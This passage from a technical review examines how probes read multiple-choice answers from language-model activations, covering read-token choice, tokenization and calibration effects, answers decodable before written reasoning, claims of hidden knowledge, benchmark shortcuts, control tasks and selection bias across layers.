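A feature that fails the screen may still be useful. The percentiles only compare features with one another, and a feature has to pass on all four scores. If the scores were independent, only 0.8⁴ = 41% of features would pass in a single setting, even if none had a serious problem. The screen also removes features that follow the correct answer's letter. That makes sense in a search for general causes of error, but we would expect a model to represent the letter at the final prompt token, so many features there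 should fail simply because they follow it.

Even the features that passed had little effect on the answers. When the researchers changed selected features in the question and the options, they corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for randomly chosen features. At the final prompt token, changing the selected features moved the margin less than changing random ones.

### What attention probes add

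Attention probes are most useful when the researcher doesn't know in advance which token will carry the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used them on two models that reason at length before they answer multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

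These are prediction probes, trained on the letter the model eventually gives. During training, Boppana and colleagues cut each text off at a random point so that the probes would learn to predict the answer from incomplete text. They then tested the probes at every point in the text and averaged the accuracy within each question, then across all questions.

For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the best attention probe reached 87.98%, compared with 31.85% for the best linear probe on a single token. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.24%. Without further training, the attention probe scored 67.77% on GPQA-Diamond.

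The large gap between the attention probe and the linear probe is weak evidence about how well a linear probe would work on the final prompt token. The linear probe had to predict the answer with the same weights from any token in a long text, including words unrelated to the choice. Its accuracy rose slightly towards the end of the response. A colon or bracket after "Answer" has the same role in every prompt, so predicting the answer from that token with a linear probe is much easier.

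The attention probe's advantage was that it could track the answer through the text. On MMLU-Redux, it could often predict the answer from the start of the reasoning, well before another language model could infer it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, its accuracy started much lower and rose gradually. The probe's confidence was also reliable enough to use for stopping the reasoning early. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux while keeping 97% of the original accuracy.

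### Comparisons made by the probe

An attention probe can predict the answer before the model has compared the options. In the earlier example, the option boundaries contain marks of 0.2 for Venus, 0.9 for Mercury, 0.1 for Mars and 0.3 for Earth. Suppose each boundary's vector also records the option's place in the list, and the model has not yet combined the four marks.

If q multiplies each mark by 10, the attention scores are 2, 9, 1 and 3, and the softmax gives Mercury a weight of 0.996. If the value vectors read each option's place in the list, the probe outputs "second". The probe has compared the marks from four tokens and looked up the place of the highest, much as attention heads at the answer prompt might do later. Its success would show that the model had evaluated the options, but not that it had chosen one.

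The weights do not resolve this. Almost all of the weight in the example is on one token, but the probe found that token by comparing it with the others, so the answer was not necessarily stored there.

Boppana and colleagues argue from the random-label result that their probe reads out existing information rather than doing a separate computation. The result does show that the probe has no built-in way to get the right letters. But random labels contain no information about the model's answers, so even a very powerful probe trained on them would fail to predict those answers. The test therefore can't rule out that a probe trained on real labels learns to compare the options itself.

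The lower accuracy at the start of GPQA-Diamond is better evidence that the probe doesn't solve the questions by itself. All four options are already in the prompt, yet the probe needs information that appears only as the model reasons. Part of the difference could come from the change of dataset, since Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on MMLU-Redux. Training it further on about 20 GPQA-Diamond questions made almost no difference, but 20 questions may be too few to adapt it.

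They also cut the reasoning off and made the model answer immediately. On MMLU-Redux, these forced answers also predicted the eventual answer well from an early point, which confirms that the information was available. But the model processes several more tokens before giving the forced answer, so it could make the comparison during those steps.

A linear probe at one fixed token, such as the blank line after the options, would be a stricter test than an attention probe because it can't combine information from different tokens. If it performed as well as the attention probe, the model must already have brought the relevant information together at that token, even if the probe still made the final comparison.

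## Does it matter which token of the answer prompt is read?

The choice of token matters because the final prompt token may be a colon, a space, an opening bracket or a newline from a chat template, and the model doesn't always answer immediately after it. A single extra space in the prompt can change a model's accuracy by several points. If a chat model begins its reply with something other than the answer, a probe at the final prompt token loses the main advantage of reading there.

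### Different tokens in last place

Researchers often write that they probe "the last token", but which token that is depends on how the prompt ends.

| End of the prompt | Final prompt token | What the model produces next |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" | Colon | A letter with a space before it |
| "Answer: " | Space | A letter |
| "Answer: (" | Opening bracket | A letter |
| Chat template, reply not yet begun | Newline | The first token of any reply |
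| "Let's think step by step:" | Colon | The first word of the reasoning |

The colon's role differs between rows. In the planet question, the colon's vector only has to predict the bracket after it. This fits the patching results of Wong and colleagues, where the effect on the answer rose sharply only at the bracket. In a prompt that stops at "Answer:", the colon's vector produces the answer letter. Two studies that probe the colon may therefore not be comparable.

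Chat templates add more tokens after the user's text. The Qwen3 template adds five: a marker that closes the user's turn, a newline, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another newline. If the user's text ends with "Answer:", the final prompt token is therefore the last newline, not the colon. To make the colon the final token again, the researcher can start the model's reply with "Answer:", which is called *prefilling*.

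### The space before the letter

A space normally comes between "Answer:" and the letter, and the researcher can either include it in the prompt or leave it for the model to produce. In the diagram, an underscore stands for a space and vertical bars separate the tokens.

```
Prompt        Model produces    Tokens
Answer:       _A                Answer | : | _A
Answer:_      A                 Answer | : | _ | A
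```

The finished text is the same, but " A" and "A" are different tokens, with different embeddings and different rows in the unembedding matrix. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. A researcher who applies the logit lens at the colon needs the rows for the letters with a leading space, because the rows for the plain letters give scores for tokens that the model is unlikely to produce there.

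Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found published studies that end the prompt with "Answer:" and others that add a space after the colon. With the added space, the model answers with the plain letter, which is the same token as the label in the list of options and so might be easier to copy. But a tokenizer that processes "Answer: A" as one string joins the space to the letter, so the model has probably seen that form more often in training.

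They compared the two endings on 15 models, measuring calibration as well as accuracy. A model is well calibrated if it gets about 80% of questions right when it gives its answers a probability of 80%. To calculate the *expected calibration error* (ECE), they sorted the answers into ten groups by the model's confidence and took a weighted average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

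where n_m is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose a model is 90% confident on half of the questions and gets 84% of them right, and is 60% confident on the other half and gets 58% right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 percentage points.

The table gives results on MMLU for five of the models, all in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, space in prompt | Accuracy, space with letter | ECE, space in prompt | ECE, space with letter |
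|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.82 | 74.62 | 2.95 | 1.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 3.91 | 4.87 |

All 15 models were more accurate when the space was part of the letter's token, 13 of them significantly, and 12 were better calibrated. The last two rows show that this tokenization choice also changes which model ranks first. Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy changed by 11.7 points on one of five further benchmarks.

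With numbered options, both endings give the same tokens because Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits " 1" into a space and a "1". Accuracy was 62.21% either way, so the effect seems to come from the tokens. The effect was smaller and no longer significant when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned in writing before answering.

These experiments measured the models' outputs and did not use probes, but they have consequences for probing. Under the causal mask, the colon's vector is the same whether or not a space follows it, so a probe at the colon gives identical results in both prompts, even though the model's answer can differ. In the prompt with the extra space, the scores for " A" to " D" at the colon show which letter the model would have chosen without that space, and the scores for "A" to "D" at the space show which letter it actually chooses.

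A prediction probe's labels must therefore come from the same ending as its activations. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy differs by 2.46 points between the endings, so its answers differ on at least 345 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions. The true number is probably higher, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out in the accuracy difference.

### When the reply begins with something else

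The last-layer guarantee covers only the next token. If the model is about to write "The correct answer is B", its vector at the template newline has to produce "The", and the letter comes several tokens later. A researcher can still compare the scores of A, B, C and D at the newline, but none of them is the token the model is about to write.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, studied an extreme case. They showed a model a multiple-choice question about a passage, along with a short note on the passage, and asked how many of 100 readers of the note would answer correctly. The model had to reply with 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90, but the quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer with A, B, C or D.

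On 118 of 120 prompts, the most probable first token in Qwen3-4B's reply was one of the letters. The median total probability of the five numbers was about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. In one example, the model first answered the quoted question with "A" and then gave its forecast, "50", on the next line.

The usual way of scoring hides this problem because it rescales the probabilities of the permitted answers to add up to one. If "50" has a probability of 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ and "70" has 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, rescaling turns them into 25% and 75%, which gives a seemingly sensible forecast of 65. Such forecasts predicted whether the reader answered correctly with an average AUC of 0.493 across three Qwen3 models, which is no better than chance. When Guo and colleagues prefilled the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about ", the AUC rose to 0.615.

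Deleting the quoted question's instruction also stopped the three Qwen3 models from starting their responses with a letter. A probe at the newline in the original prompt might well have found the answer to the quoted question, and a researcher expecting a forecast would have misread the result.

The scores can still be useful when the probability is low. Guo and colleagues also tested a method from lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating a model's uncertainty, in which the model is asked whether a proposed answer is true and the score is the probability of the word "True". On MMLU questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the Qwen3 models, which were much more likely to reply with a letter. The probability of "True" alone predicted correctness no better than chance, but the probability of "True" relative to "False" reached an AUC of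 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on a set of trivia questions. The vector therefore contained relevant information even though the model was about to write something else.

Before probing the final prompt token, a researcher should add up the probabilities of the four letters there. If the total is close to one, the model is about to answer. If it is close to zero, a probe may still succeed, but the last-layer guarantee does not apply to the answer the model eventually writes. The researcher should also check that the options begin with different tokens. If the tokenizer splits " 1" and " 2" into a space and a digit, every option begins with the same space token.

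In *"My answer is C"* (2024), Wang, Ma and colleagues compared the first-token probabilities of chat models with the answers in their written replies. According to Guo and colleagues, the two disagreed on some questions even when the prompt told the model to start with a single letter. On those questions, a prediction probe trained on the most probable letter and one trained on the written answer would have different labels for the same vector.

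### An apparent case for reading earlier

In one study, probes were more accurate at a token before the end of the prompt. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, trained linear probes on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to distinguish short-term from long-term courses of action. The best probe's accuracy was about 93% at the newline that ends the chat template, and accuracy rose to 99.2% when they read the last token of the user's text instead.

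The difference is based on few examples. The dataset had 600 prompts, so a 20% test set has 120. An accuracy of 99.2% means one error, and 93% means about eight. Both figures also come from each token's best layer, which favours the token whose highest score was raised most by chance.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also report that the vector separating the two classes was more than ten times longer at the new position, and they describe the earlier vector as essentially noise. But a probe can't reach 93% on balanced pairs by reading noise. The vector's length is a poor guide to how well the classes are separated, because activations can be larger at one token than at another. Suppose the two class averages are 2.6 apart at the newline, with a standard deviation of 1, and 30 apart at the earlier token, with a standard deviation of 15. The classes are then better separated at the newline, by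 2.6 standard deviations compared with 2 at the earlier token.

More importantly, each prompt contained a question and *one* of its two possible answers, and the label recorded whether that answer was short-term or long-term, so the probes did not have to find a decision by the model. The last token of the user's text was the last token of that answer. It is as if we added "Mercury" to one copy of the planet question and "Venus" to another, and trained a probe to tell the copies apart. The probe should do best at the planet's name, regardless of which answer the model would choose.

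The dataset avoided obvious time words, and the researchers kept both answers to a question in the same training or test set. This makes it more likely that the probe detected the answer's meaning and not just a few words. But the meaning of a supplied answer is a property of the text, so the gain from 93% to 99.2% is no evidence that the model's own judgment is easier to read there.

Another experiment in the same study suggests the opposite. The researchers gave the model both options and plotted its activations at layer 31, grouped by the option it preferred. The two groups overlapped heavily at the marker that closes the user's turn but were clearly separate three tokens later, at the word "assistant". The preference seems to form in the template tokens in this model, although the evidence comes from plots and not from a comparison of probe accuracies.

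For other information, the exact token hardly matters. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a chain of arithmetic steps contained an error. By layer 19, accuracy was above 93% at the end-of-turn marker, at "assistant" and at the last token.

### Adding a token to read at

A researcher can also add a token just for reading. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a new special token at the end of each prompt. The token has no learned meaning, because the model never saw it in training and they did not train it afterwards. To compare prompts that ask for the correct options with prompts that ask for the wrong ones, they padded the instructions so that the token had the same position in both.

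Adding a token might change the model's behaviour, so Gao and colleagues compared accuracy with and without it on 1,015 Chinese medical questions. GLM-4-9B went from 812 correct answers to 810 and Qwen-2.5-7B from 882 to 885. These small changes are reassuring, but changes to individual answers can cancel out in the totals. They also scored only the four letters at the last layer, so the test doesn't cover effects that build up over a longer written reply.

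In the middle layers, the two kinds of prompt produced clearly different vectors at the new token. Swapping these vectors between the prompts raised accuracy by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the model, the benchmark and the type of prompt. The same swap at the last token of the original prompt's content changed the replies much less. When the researchers placed the new token before the options or the question and swapped the vectors there, more than 95% of the replies were incoherent or unusable.

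The new token therefore holds information that affects the reply, at least when it comes last. Gao and colleagues found information there about the type of instruction, not the chosen option. They did not compare answer probes at the new token and at a colon, so we don't know whether the new token is a better place to read the answer. Like the bracket, it is the same in every prompt, and it works with any template. But the model was never trained on such a token and may process it in unusual ways.

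### Reading before written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the final prompt token may come hundreds of tokens before the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether the answer can already be decoded at that token. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks with two options each. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they read the probe at that colon.

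Their probe compares average activations. With μ_yes and μ_no as the average vectors before "yes" and "no" answers, the probe's direction is

w = μ_yes − μ_no,

and a new question's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and w. The labels are the model's own final answers, so this is a prediction probe. "Yes" was sometimes option A and sometimes option B, which means that the probe could not succeed by detecting a letter.

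The table gives the probes' AUC, along with Gemma 2 9B's accuracy when it answered immediately and when it reasoned first.

| Task | AUC, range over five models | AUC, Gemma 2 9B | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 0.999 | 87.4 | 87.8 |
| Is the behaviour socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 0.996 | 89.8 | 88.6 |
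| Is the sports statement plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 0.956 | 77.8 | 89.0 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 | 0.878 | 65.4 | 89.6 |

AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was lowest on the logic task, where reasoning helped Gemma 2 9B most. We would expect this if the models often reach an answer to the easier questions before they start writing and work out the harder ones as they write.

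In another test that supports this, Cox and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly and replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. But an answer that a probe can decode early can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, more than half of the answers on the anachronism task changed in every model, even though the answer had been almost perfectly decodable at the colon.

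They then added multiples of w to the activations to push the model towards the opposite answer. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, another version of the study, states in its abstract that this changed the answer in over 50% of cases, while the full paper says only that it often did. The 50% figure means little by itself, because a model so disrupted that it guesses at random between two options will also change half of its answers. Random directions of the same length did approach 50% at high strengths. But w always changed more answers than the random directions did, which is better evidence, and the difference was largest in the two biggest models.

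The steering also doesn't show that the models use the vector at the colon. Cox and colleagues left the colon alone and changed every token after it, including those that state the answer. They acknowledge that part of the effect may come from pushing the final answer directly. Steering the reasoning but not the answer would help separate this direct effect from any effect through the reasoning.

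Whether a probe works at the colon may also depend on the kind of answer. Cox and colleagues suggest that their probes detect general concepts such as "implausible", which mean the same thing in every question of a task. Ordinary multiple-choice questions, such as the planet question, have no such concept. The answer to one is "Mercury" and the answer to another is "1945", so a linear probe has to rely on the option's position, its letter or a mark of correctness.

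This may be why another experiment had much less success. The experimenter gave 500 two-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to Gemma 3 27B and trained linear probes on single tokens of its written reasoning to predict whether A or B was correct. The reasoning averaged about 260 tokens. The probes' accuracy stayed close to chance until about 40 tokens from the end and reached the model's own accuracy only in the last ten. With so few questions and vectors of about 5,000 components, the probes may also have missed a weaker signal. Boppana and colleagues, who used attention probes and much larger models, could often predict the answer from the start of the reasoning.

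In Gemma 2 9B, the same experimenter found that probe accuracy dropped suddenly at the last token. By then the model had output its answer and only had to write closing symbols, which were the same in every reply. The experimenter suggested that the model no longer needed the answer at that point. However, the relative probability of "A" and "B" at that token still predicted the answer well, so the information was still in the vector and the trained probe had failed to detect it.

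## Does a correct answer decoded at the colon show that the model knows it?

A correct answer decoded at the colon does not by itself show that the model knows it. A knowledge probe that finds the correct answer more often than the model does may have detected knowledge the model failed to use, but it may also have learned regularities in the benchmark or corrected a bias in the model's choices. Its measured accuracy will also be too high if the researcher uses the test questions to pick the best of many layers and tokens. Park and colleagues argue that models have hidden knowledge at the answer prompt, and their results differ sharply between benchmarks.

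### Two probes on the same vector

Park and colleagues trained a knowledge probe and a prediction probe on the same vectors from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their prompts end in "Answer: (" or "The correct answer is (", so the probes read at a bracket, not a colon. They tried 32 prompt formats and kept the one that spread the model's answers most evenly over the options. They also showed each question with its options in several orders, so that the correct answer appeared equally often in each position.

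The table gives each model's accuracy, the knowledge probe's gain over it in percentage points, and how often the model and the probe picked the same option. GSM8k contains school maths problems, BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks, and PubMedQA contains questions about medical abstracts. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on social stereotypes.

| Benchmark | Qwen, accuracy | Probe's gain | Same option (%) | Llama, accuracy | Probe's gain | Same option (%) |
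|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 47.8 | +2.5 | 60.3 | 32.6 | +4.1 | 53.7 |
| BBH, algorithmic | 51.0 | +4.4 | 69.6 | 45.1 | +5.5 | 62.1 |
| BBH, language | 61.1 | +5.1 | 69.8 | 59.6 | +3.9 | 73.9 |
| MMLU Humanities | 59.9 | +2.6 | 78.5 | 58.6 | +3.4 | 77.9 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 78.8 | +0.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | −0.6 | 90.5 |
| MMLU STEM | 65.2 | +0.2 | 89.7 | 54.7 | +0.2 | 91.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 85.0 | +0.2 | 98.0 |
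| PubMedQA | 72.3 | −0.3 | 89.8 | 75.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8 | +21.3 | 61.8 | 56.7 | +19.6 | 62.1 |
| BBQ-Age | 83.2 | +9.3 | 84.0 | 59.9 | +29.3 | 59.2 |
| BBQ-Religion | 79.6 | +0.7 | 98.5 | 67.6 | +10.6 | 79.1 |

On MMLU STEM, ARC-Challenge and PubMedQA, the probe recovered almost nothing beyond the model's own answers. The large gains were on TruthfulQA and BBQ.

Park and colleagues also use disagreement between the probe and the model to measure the gap between knowledge and prediction, but this counts the probe's own mistakes as part of the gap. On GSM8k, Qwen and its probe disagreed on 39.7% of questions, but the probe was only 2.5 points more accurate, so it was wrong in many of those cases. On TruthfulQA, however, the three Qwen figures imply that the probe was right and the model wrong on 21% to 30% of questions, while the reverse happened on at most 8%.

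### From a better probe to a model that knows

The argument for hidden knowledge has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The knowledge probe finds the correct option more often than the model does.
2. The vector it reads therefore contains information about the correct option that the model's answer does not reflect.
3. This information comes from the model's evaluation of the options as answers to the question.
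4. The model could have used it to answer.
5. So the model knows the answer and fails to give it.

The first premise is a measurement, which selection can inflate. The second doesn't follow automatically, because the probe was trained on hundreds or thousands of correct answers from the same benchmark, which gives it an advantage over the model. Some of its gain may come from those labels rather than from extra information in the vector.

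The third premise fails if the vector contains information only about the wording of the options. The fourth needs evidence from interventions, because probes can detect features that a model doesn't use. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes this in its summary of earlier work.

The conclusion also depends on what "knows" means. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) defines a model's knowledge at a layer as how well a linear classifier can predict the answer from its activations. Under this definition, the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. But a model would then "know" an answer even if the classifier succeeded only because correct options tend to be longer.

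### Regularities in BBQ and TruthfulQA

A typical BBQ question might mention an older and a younger person and ask which of them is forgetful. When the passage doesn't give enough information to tell, the correct option is "undetermined". According to Park and colleagues, this is the correct answer to about half of the questions, but Llama chose it only 13% to 27% of the time. The knowledge probes chose it 38% to 51% of the time.

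Suppose that "undetermined" is correct for 50 of 100 questions. The model chooses it for 20 of these and gets 40 of the other 50 questions right, for an accuracy of 60%. A probe makes the same choices except that it answers "undetermined" more often. It gets 25 more of the first 50 right and two fewer of the other 50, so its accuracy is 83%.

To do this, the probe needs to read from the vector where "undetermined" is in the list and whether the passage seems to leave the question open. The second is real information about the question. But the training labels set how much evidence the probe requires before choosing "undetermined", and the model never received those labels. Park and colleagues suggest that the models override their knowledge because they prefer definite answers. The example fits that explanation too, so the gain alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

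In TruthfulQA, true and false answers tend to differ in wording. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six features of an answer's text, such as its length and number of negations. Without access to the questions, it separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Removing the count of negations lowered this to 62.5%. The project page reports that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. Namjoo and colleagues point out that this is partly natural, because the questions are about common misconceptions and the right reply is often a denial.

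The original multiple-choice version had further shortcuts. If two options mean the same thing, neither can be the only correct answer, and the option least like the others is often correct. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) calculated that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden. Qwen's knowledge probe scored close to that, at 80.1%, although the two tests used different questions and numbers of options.

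*New improved multiple choice truthfulqa* responds with a version of TruthfulQA that has two options per question. It reports that models in 2021 and 2022 did not seem to exploit such shortcuts much. This supports using the benchmark to test models, but not to test probes. If a model ignores a shortcut and a probe learns it from the labels, the probe will beat the model without detecting any hidden knowledge.

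The newer version has shortcuts too. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to choose among the options without seeing the question. It reached 83% on the two-option TruthfulQA. On MMLU, where chance is 25%, it reached 39%, well below the accuracy of the models that Park and colleagues tested. Learning the wording of the options would therefore help a probe much less on MMLU, which matches the small gains on that benchmark.

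The probe could use these shortcuts only if the vector at the bracket contained something like "the second option opens with a denial". This is possible, but nobody has shown it for these models.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve just by learning its labels. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from its vector. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "planet" might always count as an adverb. A probe can get these tags right only by memorizing which word has which tag. They define

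selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network's slightly higher accuracy is weaker evidence about the vectors because the network could memorize almost any tags.

Accuracy and selectivity can also rank places in a model differently. In ELMo, an older language model, the first layer gave the linear probe higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer. The same could happen with read positions, because words are easier to identify at the option content than at the bracket.

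Control tasks don't transfer directly to multiple-choice questions, because words from the training sentences recur in the test sentences but questions usually don't. If each question is assigned a random letter, no probe can beat 25% on new questions, so selectivity is just the real probe's accuracy above chance. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the related criticism that the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer, so the task may not resemble natural language.

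A better control keeps the pattern the probe might be relying on and removes any other link between states and labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting how early a state is. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same point in the reasoning. The real probes' AUC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes detected more than position.

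A similar control would work for TruthfulQA. A researcher could train a classifier on the wording of the options, group the questions by the position of the option it scores highest, and shuffle the correct-answer positions among the questions in each group. This would preserve the link between wording and correctness while breaking the link to the question's content. If a probe trained on the true labels reached 80% accuracy and one trained on the shuffled labels reached 60%, about 20 points would depend on more than the wording that the classifier captured.

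### Text-only baselines

A simpler check is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text. Park and colleagues don't report this baseline, so we can't tell how much of the 20-point gain on TruthfulQA comes from wording.

The result depends on which classifier the researcher uses. A classifier with six hand-made features will miss some regularities, so it underestimates what a probe could learn from wording. A fine-tuned language model is a stronger baseline, but it may use factual knowledge to recognize a true option without seeing the question. Namjoo and colleagues make this point about methods that filter out questions language models can answer from the options alone. It helps to report results from both kinds of classifier.

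Villuri and colleagues gave models a set of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, yes or no. In Qwen3-0.6B, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.964. Among their text baselines, a measure of word overlap reached 0.759 and a general-purpose text encoder 0.642, so wording is unlikely to explain the probe's success. The probe also reached 0.897 when the false conclusions used almost exactly the same words as the true ones.

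In the same comparison on free-form replies, however, ten features of the answer's text matched or beat the probes when the researchers tested both on new kinds of questions.

Another possible baseline is a probe on a different model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a model has private information about its own errors by measuring how much better a probe on the model's own activations predicts them than this baseline does. The baseline suits claims about private information better than claims about knowledge. In the logic task, a probe on Phi-3.5 reached 0.990, higher than the probe on Qwen3-0.6B itself. That doesn't show that Qwen lacks the answer, since both models can know it.

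### Correcting a bias in the letters

A knowledge probe can also be more accurate than the model by correcting the model's preference for certain letters. At the last layer, the probe can copy the model's own weights for the letters, and training can then adjust the constants b_k. Suppose the model's logits are 2.0 for A, 1.6 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.3 for D, and it favours A by about 1 point on every question. A probe that sets b_A to −1 gives A a score of 1.0 and chooses B, using only information that was already in the model's output.

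Villuri and colleagues found an extreme case of such a bias. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 of their logic questions, half of which had the answer "no". They calculated the margin

m = z(yes) − z(no),

where z is the logit of each answer. The margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. But its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model said "yes" every time. When the researchers replaced zero with a threshold fitted on other questions, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

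The probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's in this model, but only 0.008 higher in Qwen3-8B. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the output logits already contain most of what researchers call hidden knowledge.

This conclusion is well supported for their logic task but less so elsewhere. Another task asked the model to work out where an ant ended up after a short series of moves. The probe reached 0.70 and the margin 0.59, so the activations contained information that a new threshold could not recover. Both tasks also required a yes-or-no answer, not a choice among four options.

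To limit letter bias, Park and colleagues chose balanced prompt formats and varied the order of the options. The near-zero gains on MMLU STEM and ARC-Challenge suggest that little general letter bias remained, since a probe would have corrected it there too. But the most balanced of 32 formats may still be unbalanced, and a bias towards a type of content, such as definite answers on BBQ, is not a letter bias.

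To test directly whether letter bias explains the probe's gain, one could add a separate constant to each letter's logit, fit the constants on the training questions, and compare the corrected model with the probe. If Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7% to about 75%, the probe would add almost nothing beyond this correction. If it stayed near 57%, letter bias could not explain the gain.

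### The best of many layers and tokens

Researchers often train a probe at every layer for each of several tokens and report the best one. Suppose a researcher probes six tokens at each of a model's 36 layers, for 216 probes in total. If none of the vectors contains the answer, each probe has a 25% chance of guessing right.

Wong and colleagues had about 237 test questions. With that number, the standard deviation of a probe's accuracy is

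√(0.25 × 0.75 / 237) = 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. The highest of 216 independent results is typically about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. The best probe would therefore score about 25 + 2.8 × 2.8 = 33% by luck alone.

The results are not independent, because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream and all the probes are tested on the same questions. If the 216 combinations behaved like 20 independent ones, the best would score about 30%. Using more test questions also lowers the best score. With 10,000, it would be only about 26%, even if all 216 probes were independent.

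The researcher can remove this bias by choosing the layer and token on one set of questions and measuring accuracy once on another. A combination that scored well by chance on the first set is no more likely than any other to do so on the second, so in the example its expected accuracy returns to 25%.

Park and colleagues used a validation set to choose layers. They considered only those where the prediction probe exceeded 85% accuracy, and among these they chose the ones with the most accurate knowledge probes. Villuri and colleagues repeated the choice of layer inside every round of cross-validation. In Qwen3-0.6B, they selected layer 18 in all 30 rounds, and the result differed by at most 0.001 from the one without this precaution. Layer selection therefore doesn't explain the main results of either study.

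Repeated questions can also make a test set look larger than it is. The TruthfulQA test set of Park and colleagues has 2,208 entries, but each question appears in several orders. The dataset sizes suggest eight orders per question, which would leave about 276 different questions. A gain of 20 points would then be about 55 questions, which is still far too many to be due to chance.

### Angles between the probes

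Park and colleagues also measured the average angle between the knowledge and prediction subspaces, which are the small subspaces spanned by each probe's weight vectors. On the three benchmarks where the probe and the model disagreed most, the angle was 60° to 80° in the early and middle layers and close to 90° in the late layers. Random subspaces are about 88.7° apart. Park and colleagues conclude that the model represents the correct answer and its own prediction along different directions.

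Directions at right angles can still carry similar information. Suppose the vectors for three questions are (1, 1.1), (2, 1.9) and (3, 3.2), and one probe reads the first component while another reads the second. The probes' directions are 90° apart, but their scores rise together. Park and colleagues also measured how similar the activations were when projected onto the two subspaces. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces.

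Two probes can also point in different directions because the training data allow many solutions. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared a probe's weights with the contrast between groups of activations on a three-way task. The two directions were clearly different, but their accuracy was nearly equal, at 51.2% and 51.5%. A useful baseline would be the angle between two knowledge probes trained on different halves of the questions. If that angle were also close to 90°, the angle between the knowledge and prediction probes would be weak evidence that the model represents knowledge and prediction differently.

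Benchmarks with larger angles between the two probes' weights also had more disagreement between the probe and the model. Across eight benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.976 in Llama and 0.619 in Qwen, though the Qwen result was not statistically significant. Part of this correlation may come from the method. The two probes' labels differ much more often on TruthfulQA than on ARC-Challenge, which pushes their weights further apart whatever the reason for the model's errors.

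### Moving the prediction towards the knowledge probe

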